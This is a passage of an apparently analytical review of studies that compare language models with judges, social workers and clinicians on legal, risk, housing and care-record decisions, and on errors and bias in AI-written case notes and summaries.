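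Some judges sat in Wyoming, where the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied the place of the accident and which person was more sympathetic, for example by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

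In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5. It chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 applied the law more consistently than the judges did, but not that it was better at ignoring sympathy.

The overall figure of 52% combines very different results from the two states. The paper's figures show that 10 of the 13 judges in Wyoming followed the law (77%), compared with 22 of the 48 in South Dakota (46%). Most of the judges were applying South Dakota's vaguer law, which lowers the overall figure. The size of the difference between the states is uncertain because there were so few judges in Wyoming.

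The next table shows how often other models chose the correct state, in per cent.

| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 90 |
| o4-mini | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 |

None of the models showed a sympathy effect. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong because it always chose the state where both people had lived. Its decisions were stable, but half were wrong, so a model unaffected by sympathy for the parties can still misapply the rule.

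### When ignoring the circumstances is a fault

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Formalism is legal scholars' term for applying written law strictly. Legal realists argue that judges also consider justice and consequences, and many realists think they should. On this view, departing from a rule to avoid a bad outcome is part of a judge's job, and a model that never does so is defective.

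The damages case partly supports this objection. The judges applied the Kansas limit in 32% of the cases where the law required it and in 30% of those where the law ruled it out, so the legal test seems to have made little difference. They may have thought it unfair to deny a badly injured woman two thirds of her compensation. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the limit. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit as unconstitutional in 2019, after the experiment.

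South Dakota's test may also permit more than one answer. It lists the place of the injury, the place of the conduct that caused it, the homes of the parties and the centre of their relationship. Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who gives more weight to the place of the accident is necessarily wrong. If they are right, the figures of 52% for the judges and 100% for GPT-5 overstate the gap between them.

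Discretion doesn't explain all of the judges' departures. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that counted as wrong, the judge wrote that the two people lived in different states. That was true only because the driver had moved after the accident, and the legal test is where people lived when it happened. These judges may have had other motives they did not write down, but their stated reasoning contains a plain mistake.

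Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided the war-crimes appeal as students did. This argument is weak because people can become better judges overall with experience and still pick up some bad habits. A man's work for reconciliation after a war has little bearing on whether he helped commit crimes during it, though Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as evidence about his intentions. If his later conduct is irrelevant, the students and GPT-4o were right to disregard it.

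Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York as a point in favour of formalism. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. A statistical model that predicted the risk from criminal history and similar facts could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without an increase in crime. Posner and Saran answer that few legal questions reduce to one measurable outcome. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they recommend using AI to support judges rather than to replace them.

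Criminal sentencing leaves judges more discretion than either of the replicated cases does. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from models and judges with the judges' average. Every model's sentences were closer to that average than the judges' were, and the researchers suggest that models with suitable prompts can sentence more accurately.

This is good evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. Suppose four judges impose 2, 4, 6 and 8 years for the same crime. The average sentence is 5 years, and the judges differ from it by 2 years on average. A model that always imposes 6.5 years differs from it by only 1.5, so the model looks more accurate than the judges, yet it gives every defendant a year and a half more than the judges' average. If some of the differences between judges reflect good reasons for mercy, a model close to the average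 could miss those reasons.

Some rules make personal circumstances relevant to the decision. Chun and Elkins name disability accommodation, asylum and end-of-life care as areas where indifference to a person's story could be harmful. They left out immigration rules with broad exceptions because an account of hardship might legitimately support a claim under those rules. We can therefore learn little from their results about decisions in which hardship counts as evidence.

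Such decisions need a different positive control. An experimenter could add a rule that a serious illness excuses a late appeal, then vary whether the student was ill and how movingly the student writes. A good decision-maker would respond only to the illness. A model that has learned to dismiss every hardship story would fail this test but pass the one with the mortgage.

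## Offender, child protection and housing case files

Loan applicants and students write their own pleas, but a professional usually writes most of the file used to decide whether to release a prisoner, remove a child from a family or house someone who sleeps on the street. Few of these decisions follow a fixed threshold like the mortgage lender's, so the professional's choice of words and facts can influence the outcome more.

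Poor case files can harm people even when no language model is involved. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the tool that Catalonia uses to assess prisoners, cites investigative reporting on other tools, including cases where record-keeping errors contributed to prisoners being denied parole despite substantial progress.

### How people read these files

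*Framing Family Risk in Child Protection* (2026) reports a randomised survey of 411 social workers. The researchers varied the framing of a family's story in a vignette, then asked about the family's situation, the risk to the children and the family's strengths. Language models could be given the same vignettes and questions, so that their answers could be compared directly with those of the social workers.

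Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, added details to a case file instead of changing its story. They gave 308 people a file about an invented man sentenced to four years in prison for raping a colleague. The participants scored him on four items of the BARR-2002R, a scale that predicts reoffending from age at release and criminal history. They learned that the correct score meant below-average risk, with a 12% chance of another violent or sexual offence within five years. They then said whether their own assessment would be below, equal to or above the score.

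One group read only the facts that the scale required. The other two also read details that Oberlader and Verschuere chose to make the man seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for the victim. One of these groups read the details before scoring and the other after.

| Extra details | People | Departed from the score | Departures that went upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 48% | 96% |
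| Before scoring | 99 | 76% | 96% |
| After scoring | 103 | 72% | 95% |

The details made people much more likely to rate the man above his score, and holding them back until after the scoring hardly helped. In the whole sample, the data were 7.6 times as likely if reading the details later had no benefit as if it had one. The evidence against a benefit was weaker among participants who had scored him correctly, with a ratio of only 2.8.

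The details were irrelevant to the scale's items but may still have been relevant to the man's risk. Someone could believe that a lack of empathy predicts reoffending, and because the man was invented, he has no later record to test that belief against. Even without the extra details, nearly half of the participants went above the score, often because they expected sex offenders in general to reoffend more. The experiment used a single case, and 259 of the 308 participants had no experience of risk assessment.

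Training does not remove these influences. Oberlader and Verschuere cite an experiment in which trained practitioners rated an offender as more likely to reoffend when they thought they were working for the prosecution rather than the defence. The effect was smaller with a highly standardised scale than with a less standardised one.

They also cite studies in which experts regularly overrode such scales, almost always to raise the risk rating, and made the predictions less accurate. The study of the Catalan tool cites recent work that seems to conflict with this, in which assessments were most accurate when professionals followed a structured approach but could overrule the model. Both findings could be right, because an override should help when it adds a relevant fact that the scale leaves out, but do harm when it is based on an impression created by the file's author.

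### Violence risk and parole

Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared experts' and language models' ratings using the HCR-20 V3, a widely used guide to assessing the risk of violence. The guide lists ten factors about a person's history, five about their current clinical state and five about managing future risk, and leaves the overall rating to the assessor's judgement. Three criminologists, each with at least eight years' experience, and the September 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini rated the same ten invented cases from 1 (low) to 5 (high), giving 60 ratings.

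The models gave an average rating of 3.4 and the experts 2.8. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. On average, a model mentioned earlier violence 7.3 times and an expert 4.3 times. The experts recommended a gradual return to the community about twice as often as the models did, and intensive treatment about half as often. In one case, an expert noted that a patient with a violent history had controlled his impulses much better over the past six months. Claude concluded from the same file that the recurring violence meant a high risk of further violence.

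Farber suggests this may be because files record violent acts as separate, definite facts but describe motivation to change in vaguer terms that depend on context. If so, a person's rating may depend partly on how concretely someone has documented their progress. An experimenter could test this by describing the same six months of good behaviour once in general terms and once as a list of dated events. Farber only compared ratings and did not vary the wording or completeness of the cases.

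The figures are also unreliable. According to the paper, 15% of the experts' 30 ratings were at the lowest level, but that would be four and a half ratings. The confidence intervals for individual assessors are about half as wide as they should be with ten ratings each. For the agreement scores, a standard calculation with ten cases gives intervals of roughly 0.2 to 0.85 for the experts and 0.5 to 0.95 for the models, so chance could explain the difference. The experts were also currently certified to use the guide, while the models worked without its manual.

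Farber concludes that the models tend to overestimate risk. But the patients were invented, so there are no later crimes or crime-free years to show whether 2.8 or 3.4 is closer to the truth. Agreement between the models doesn't show that their ratings are right either, because three models trained on much the same text could make the same mistake.

*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a larger comparison, found the opposite tendency. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini consistently leaned towards rehabilitation when their recommendations were compared with human decisions in 150 Israeli cases of sexual, drug-related and violent crime. The models agreed with the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases, which is modest because random guessing would match a yes-or-no decision half of the time. The study did not test different versions of a file.

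The two pilots' results may be compatible. The models rated how dangerous a person was in one pilot and judged what should happen to them in the other, and a model may rate the danger as high yet favour release with treatment. Each pilot also compared the models with a different group of people, so the same model could look harsher than the experts in one and more lenient than the parole board in the other.

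Real outcomes provide a firmer standard for testing risk judgements. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) had seven language models judge the risk of rearrest from 113 parole hearing transcripts, and compared the results with a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the statistical model, without being trained for the task. The transcripts therefore seem to contain useful information that the administrative data lack, which is a good reason to let a model read them.

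But a transcript also reflects the candidate's eloquence and the board's tone, and the comparison doesn't show which parts GPT-5 used. GPT-5's stated reasons don't help much, because they did not reliably account for its predictions. A paired test could isolate the effect of fluency by making a candidate's answers more or less fluent while keeping their substance the same.

### Suicide, partner violence and substance misuse

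In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) judged models' risk ratings against those of the people described. They surveyed 180 adults about a past experience of suicidal thoughts or self-harm (52 people), violence from a partner (50) or substance misuse (78). Each person rated the highest risk they had faced as none, low, medium or high. The team turned each person's answers into a vignette, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet rated its severity.

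Both models always identified the type of risk, which was easy because each vignette contained only one main type. The next table shows the percentage of their severity ratings that matched the person's own.

| Type of risk | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 80 | 78 |
| Partner violence | 88 | 86 |
| Substance misuse | 83 | 79 |
| All | 84 | 81 |

The models did worst on suicide and self-harm, where a missed danger may be fatal. These totals don't show whether the models rated the risk too high or too low. Vowels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT rated suicide risk as less severe than health professionals did.

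The experiment shows little about sensitivity to wording because the researchers removed most differences in wording beforehand. They wrote the vignettes in a consistent tone and used GPT-4 to even out the style, so GPT-4 later rated texts it had helped write. Real disclosures are often vague or indirect. A person may mention feeling hopeless but not suicide, and a tidy vignette makes such a hint easier to find.

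In a follow-up, 111 of the participants read the vignette based on their own answers and rated its accuracy at only 3.16 out of 5 on average. The vignettes contained nothing beyond the survey answers, so the likely faults are omissions, a different emphasis or survey questions that missed what mattered to the person. Giving a model both the vignette and the person's own account would show whether these faults affect its rating.

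### Progress notes in child protection

Child protection files grow for months or years. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* proposes using language models to process them in bulk, for purposes such as predicting the severity of future abuse. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried a more modest task at a large Canadian agency. They used Llama 3.1, which was small enough to run on local computers, so the files stayed private.

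The model received one case note at a time, with one activity from the family's service plan, such as learning to control anger. It summarised the note, then answered whether the summary indicated progress on the activity. One researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand and consulted two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the agreement between the model and the researcher.

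| Length of case | Notes | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as progress | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 530 | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 925 | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 1,485 | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 3,095 | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The model saw only one note at a time, and the notes were of similar length in all four groups, so the longer cases did not overload it with text. But their notes differed in content. In long cases, new problems such as an arrest or a parent's drug use often overtook the plan, and notes about courts and visits replaced notes about the agreed activities. The model often marked these notes as progress. A supervisor who relied on the model's labels could believe that a family was working through its plan when the plan was already out of date.

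Some errors came from gaps in the text. The team had replaced people's names with a general label, so when an activity required one parent to do something, the model accepted a note about anyone doing it. It also missed a note about a parent's psychiatric admission because it did not connect a hospital's initials and the term "Form 1" with mental health care. The researcher coped better with the missing names by using pronouns and context, but she had read the other notes in the case, while the model was given only one. Part of her advantage may therefore come from how the system presented the file rather than from how well the model reads.

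Moon and colleagues did not run the model on notes with the names restored, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also did not ask it to judge the risk to a child. The researchers themselves found some notes hard to label. In one case, the plan required a professional mediator for two separated parents, but the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating instead. Management might not count this as progress on the plan, though caseworkers often help families this way.

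### Housing and homelessness

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, varied how much of the record a model received. They studied 471 homeless clients of a charity whose workers visit people on the street. Llama models used a list of facts about each client to predict the best housing the person would reach by 2021: none, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing. In a second version, the models also received a language model's summary of the workers' case notes.

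The table shows accuracy in per cent and the average gap between groups in percentage points. To calculate the gap, Lee and colleagues measured how often the model was correct for clients who reached a given type of housing. They then compared the rate for each race or gender with the rate for everyone.

| Model | Accuracy: facts only | Accuracy: with notes | Gap: facts only | Gap: with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
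| Llama 17B | 33.1 | 47.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B | 23.2 | 30.8 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama 70B, trained on past clients | 70.2 | 68.6 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the notes introduced no additional bias. That fits the trained model, whose average gap shrank by 5 points, but in the two untrained models the gap grew by 1.6 and 2.7 points. These changes are small and may be noise. The researchers tested on 15% of clients, or about 71 people. With about four men to every woman, about 14 would be women, spread over four types of housing. This sample is too small to show either that the notes are harmless or that they make a trained model fairer.

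The researchers limit their conclusion to short, heavily redacted notes and warn that longer or more narrative notes may give different results. Redaction had removed names and precise locations, which might have hinted at a client's background. The comparison also uses group averages, so it doesn't show how many clients got a different prediction when the notes were added, or whether another worker's description of the same client would have changed the prediction.

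The models were also predicting where people had ended up rather than who needed housing most. If landlords had discriminated against a group, an accurate model would predict worse housing for its members. Emphasising a client's history could make this worse. When the trained model's prompt highlighted the best housing a client had reached before 2019, as well as including the notes, accuracy stayed at 68.6% but the largest gap for any group rose from 10 to 47 points. Some groups were so small that the exact size of this increase means little.

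Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had models compare pairs of households and decide which should come first, using real vulnerability questionnaires collected in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. A program then combined the answers into a ranking. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those scores, which were not very good predictors themselves. The study did not vary the wording or completeness of the questionnaires.

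In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separated two kinds of inconsistency. Within one run, a model may prefer household A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can satisfy. The coefficient of consistency counts these circular triples:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of circular triples and $T_{\max}$ the largest number possible. Five households form ten triples, of which at most five can be circular, so one circular triple gives a coefficient of 0.8. To compare two runs, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

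$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If two runs disagree about one of the ten pairs, tau is (9 − 1)/10, which is also 0.8.

A model can be consistent within a run but not between runs. A model that picked a random order at the start of each run and kept to it would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. On data about homeless people and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen the most consistent between runs. DeepSeek often came between them on both measures.

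A household ranked just high enough to get housing could therefore lose it in a second run, even if its file hasn't changed. A test of wording in housing files would have to allow for this variation. Consistent rankings wouldn't prove that a model is fair either, since it could put the same group last in every run.

### Evidence borrowed from medicine

No published test appears to compare a language model's judgements of the same offender, child protection or housing file when the wording changes but the facts don't. In the closest experiment, *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), four models divided the care of a child between two separated parents under Czech law. One parent had one of nine risk factors, such as a history of partner violence, and was called Adam, Eve, PARENT1 or PARENT2. In the preliminary results, differences were most prominent for child abuse, partner violence, controlling behaviour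 and relocation. Three of the models gave no usable answer in 11% to 20% of runs. Because the experiment varies the parent's apparent gender, it can't show how a model's judgement changes when a social worker writes "hostile" instead of "upset".

Any claim that wording sways models in this field is therefore an extrapolation from medicine. There are two reasons to expect a similar effect. Professionals express doubt in much the same way in both fields, writing that a patient "claims" to be in pain or that a parent "claims" to have stopped drinking. These case files also contain few measurements that could offset an unfavourable description. The same was largely true of the fibromyalgia patient's record in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and that patient's treatment scores fell the most.

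However, the effect could differ in size and even in direction. A stigmatising note made models offer patients less treatment. In an offender's file, similar language might lead to closer supervision, a longer stay in prison or more help, depending on the question. A service that uses a fixed points system might see little effect, as in Chun and Elkins's mortgage cases. The models tested by Farber and by Vowels and colleagues date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so their ratings are a poor guide to what a new system would do.

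Wording is also harder to separate from fact in these files than in a patient's blood results. If a social worker writes that a father was "evasive", the word may reflect prejudice or be the only record of something she saw. A fair test would include the same observation in both versions of the file, for example that he twice declined to say where he had been. One version would add "evasive" and the other a neutral word, to keep the length equal. Social workers would have to confirm that both versions call for the same decision. A positive control would add a relevant fact, such as a recent assault.

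## Case records written or summarised by AI

In most of the cases so far, a person chose the words of the record, but in many services software now writes the first draft. An AI scribe records a conversation, transcribes it and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a note. Another model may later condense years of notes into a summary for someone new to the case. Each step can drop a fact or change its emphasis before anyone judges the risk, and a model that is given only the summary can't detect this.

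### AI note-taking in public services

Dozens of English councils are piloting AI note-taking tools in social care, usually to fill in standard templates, according to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026). CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the number of councils using them at 85. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). It found that the tools helped with paperwork, but it also heard of false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The interviews can't show how often such errors occur.

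The health service in England uses 27 different AI scribes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes errors collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient heard that they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had never discussed.

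These cases don't give an error rate either. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) cites NHS England's evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, but the results it cites are about time. Staff spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter.

*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) tested a prototype in Austrian nursing homes on 40 recordings of real conversations between care workers and residents. All the summaries contained useful information, but they also included inaccurate or irrelevant content. Because that result groups inaccurate content with irrelevant content, it doesn't show how many summaries would have misled a reader.

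Some summaries go straight to the person making a decision. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an example at the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Its triage team of about 16 people handles roughly 1,200 referrals a month, and those that arrive online now come with an AI summary. Each point in the summary cites the evidence, which caseworkers must still review themselves. Automated checks test whether the summary follows from the passages the software retrieved, but Illingworth points out that a summary could pass even if the software had missed a whole page of the referral. The service tested the tool on about 140 real cases but has not published an accuracy figure.

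### Women's and men's needs in summaries of the same notes

Even an accurate summary can make one person's needs sound smaller than another's. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, tested this on social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, written for a London council between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation of each description, then produced a copy with the person's gender swapped. Rickman excluded cases where gender might matter, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. A program also rejected pairs whose sentences differed in number or length, and 617 pairs remained after both steps.

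Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, were from 2019. The other two, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion), were small open models from 2024.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, while Gemma showed the most. The table shows how often some words and themes appeared in Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender.

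| Word or theme | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

In one pair of summaries, the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman, whose notes were otherwise identical, "is independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications". Gemma also often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man.

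Rickman picked these pairs to illustrate the pattern, and most summaries differed less. "Complex" appeared 62 more times for men, or fewer than 2 extra uses per 100 summaries. The word counts were also mixed, with "able" also more common for men but "needs" more common for women. Because the models' output varies between runs, chance could explain the difference in any single pair, but it probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. Rickman found a similar pattern in about 400 invented case notes.

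The summaries of men mentioned more illnesses mostly because the summaries of women left them out, not because the models made them up. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a summary contained a diagnosis that was absent from the notes. Gemma's summaries of men also scored as more negative on two automatic measures of sentiment. A text that names illnesses plainly will sound more negative, and in a service that allocates care by need it may get the person more help, so these scores don't show that Gemma was biased against men.

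Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision, and the two newer models in the study are far behind current ones. The 2026 tests of AI notes described below count missing and invented facts but don't compare genders, so they can't show whether current models still summarise men's and women's records differently. Llama 3's result shows that even a small model from 2024 could avoid this. A council would have to test the model it uses.

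### How often facts go missing

*One note in three* (2026) is a census of errors in notes written by commercial AI scribes. Researchers ran three products on the same 142 consultations, and 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. The share was 24.8% after excluding invented identity details and dates, since a real patient record would have supplied this information. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the products described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations.

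Services might use a second model, called an LLM judge, to compare each note with its transcript. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such judges notice that a fact is missing. Clinicians' own notes could not serve as the answer key because all 98 that the team audited differed materially from their transcripts, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some discrepancies changed the framing, as when a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, though, because a good short note can leave out much of what people said.

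The team therefore built its own answer key. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three other models checked the list. The researchers corrected the note to match the list, then deleted one fact from it. Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed inspection.

The main test used 293 notes with a missing fact. The fact was completely absent from 150 notes, partly present in 86, and fully restated elsewhere in 57. For comparison, the test also included 202 notes with added or altered content and 112 intact notes. The table shows the percentage of notes that each method flagged.

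| Method | Notes with a missing fact | Intact notes |
|---|---|---|
| Asked once whether the note is accurate | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Asked once whether it is accurate and complete | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Scored eight times for accuracy and completeness | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Facts listed, then checked one by one | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with room to reason | 36.9 | 6.2 |

The first three methods flagged notes with a missing fact hardly more often than intact ones. Asking the judge about completeness mainly made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not a fact was missing. Even the best of these ordinary judges scored the incomplete note below the intact version only 63% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. When content had been added or altered, the same judge scored the changed note lower 94% of the time.

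### Why checking fact by fact helps

A judge can check an invented allergy in the note by looking for it in the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves nothing in the note to look up. A judge who is asked only whether anything is missing doesn't know where to start. Fact-by-fact checking instead gives the judge questions with definite answers, such as whether the note records the patient's clindamycin allergy.

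Listing the facts in a judge's prompt helps it mark down incomplete notes, but having it give a separate verdict on each fact helps more. In a test on a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge gave the incomplete note the lower score in 57% of pairs. This rose to 63% with the list in its prompt and to 79% when it also gave a separate verdict on each fact.

Averaging the verdicts would lose much of this gain. A consultation has about 38 listed facts, so omitting one lowers the average by only about 2.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variation between notes. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note if any fact graded critical was absent. On the smaller set, this rule caught 20.6% of incomplete notes, compared with 7.6% for the average at the same rate of false alarms.

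Both of the better methods still miss most omissions. Suppose that 20 notes in 100 lack an important fact. The fact-by-fact method would flag about 5 of these and 2 of the intact notes. Of the 93 notes that pass, 15 (16%) would still be incomplete, compared with 20% before the check, so a note that passes is only slightly more likely to be complete. The fact-by-fact method caught none of the omissions where the deleted fact was still restated elsewhere in the note, and the single prompt caught 4 of 57. These omissions are less serious for someone who reads the whole note, but the fact could disappear if a later summary draws only on the section it was deleted from.

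The comparison also puts ordinary judges at some disadvantage, because they had no room to reason. Letting them reason closed about half of the gap in the paired test. The weakness is also more severe in some models than in others. With an ordinary prompt, a judge from the Gemini family flagged about 20% of incomplete notes and at most 3.6% of intact ones. None of the thresholds transferred to real notes from the commercial scribes, so a service would have to set its own. The lead author works for Composo, whose own judge was among those tested and did little better than chance on omissions.

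Human review is also an incomplete safeguard. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. The physicians caught a similar share of the factual errors, whereas the models missed omissions more often than factual errors.

### One fact on its way to a risk rating

In an invented case, an 84-year-old woman tells a social worker that she fell on Tuesday, couldn't get up and lay on the kitchen floor until morning. The night on the floor matters because it shows that she can't call for help. The next table shows what happens to this fact through the record.

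| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Transcript | "I fell on Tuesday. I couldn't get up, so I lay on the kitchen floor until morning." |
| Note | "Fell on Tuesday. Needed help to get up." |
| Summary of the file | "Despite a recent fall, she manages at home." |
| Risk rating | Medium |

The fact could also have disappeared earlier. If the social worker had asked whether she got up by herself and she had only shaken her head, an audio recording would contain no answer. Health Tech World's *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital body language cues* (2026) reports a review that warns of such losses. A transcription error could also turn "couldn't" into "could", much as the word "null" disappeared from the test result. In the table, the note omits how long she lay there, and the summary presents the fall as a minor exception to her independence. The model that rates the risk may then assume that the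 night on the floor didn't happen, like the systems that counted unrecorded findings as normal.

If $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_3$ are the shares of facts lost in transcription, note-writing and summarising, each counted among the facts that survived the step before, then

$$P(\text{fact reaches the rating}) = (1-l_1)(1-l_2)(1-l_3)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that three successive steps lose the mention of the night on the floor 2%, 10% and 20% of the time. The model rating the person's risk then reads about that night only about 71% of the time. If it rates such a person as high risk 80% of the time when it reads about the night and 30% of the time when it doesn't, the share rated high risk falls from 80% to about 65%, although the loss at each step doesn't look large.

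The published figures don't provide the values this formula needs. The census counts notes with failures, not the share of facts lost, and Fox and colleagues removed facts on purpose. Rickman's models summarised notes that another model had tidied, so the results don't show how they handle a faulty transcript. The experiments on short headache histories and undocumented findings measured how gaps change a judgement, but the researchers created those gaps themselves.

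None of these studies follows individual facts from a conversation to a risk rating. Two earlier experiments cover several steps at once, but neither measured which facts the summaries had lost. In MedPerturb, AI summaries of simulated conversations shifted medical students' recommendations. In the Canadian child protection study, Llama summarised each note before judging progress. A service that keeps its recordings could have a model rate each person from the transcript, the note and the summary, several times from each. A change in the ratings between one version and the next would show where to look for a missing or reworded fact.

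## Fairness when some people's cases are better documented than others'

Losing a fact between a conversation and a risk rating can harm the person the fact is about. If some groups' records lose more facts than others', or contain more expressions of doubt, the ratings can put those whole groups at a disadvantage, even when nothing in the prompt reveals anyone's group.

### The argument in steps

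1. An agency should treat people alike if their cases are alike in all relevant facts.
2. A model's risk judgement can depend on how someone has written up a case as well as on the facts.
3. Write-ups differ between groups of people, between workers and between institutions.

If all three premises hold, people with the same needs can get different treatment even when neither the agency nor its model uses a protected trait (a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions is restricted by law).

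Most people accept that like cases should be treated alike, though they may disagree about which facts are relevant. How much the write-up affects a judgement depends on the task. Stigmatising notes lowered nine models' treatment scores, while hardship stories hardly changed decisions governed by fixed rules.

Differences between groups' records cause unfairness only if they affect the model's judgements. If one clinic's staff write in capitals but this doesn't change the model's ratings, the clinic's patients are not disadvantaged. An agency therefore has to measure how often a feature appears in each group's records and how much it changes the model's judgement.

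### Doubt and missing facts in real records

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients of a five-hospital American health system. A trained program looked for words that cast doubt on a patient's honesty, such as "claims" or "malingering", and for phrases such as "poor historian", meaning someone who gives an unreliable account. The program took context into account, so it counted "He insists he has stopped drinking" as doubt, but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist".

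Only 0.82% of the notes contained such language. After adjustment for age, insurance, addiction, severe mental illness, hospital department and other factors, the odds compared with White patients were 29% higher for Black patients, about the same for Hispanic patients and 15% lower for Asian patients. Clinicians were also less likely to call Black patients "good historians". But terms for drug-seeking appeared less often in Black patients' notes after adjustment. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these terms for Black patients because they know the stereotype.

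Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, used a much broader definition and found doubt in 71% of 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals. The odds of doubt under this definition were 21% higher for Black patients than for White patients. Their list includes "reports" and "denies", which each appeared in about 42% of notes. Doctors routinely write "denies chest pain" about a patient who has none, so many of these notes probably express no real doubt. "Claims", a clearer sign of doubt, appeared in 0.17% of notes at one hospital and 0.40% at another, though the hospitals also treated different kinds of patients.

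A third estimate is much higher. *Challenges and opportunities in perinatal public health* cites a 2022 study in which Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of a negative descriptor in their notes. All three comparisons show a difference in the same direction, but its size depends heavily on which words are counted.

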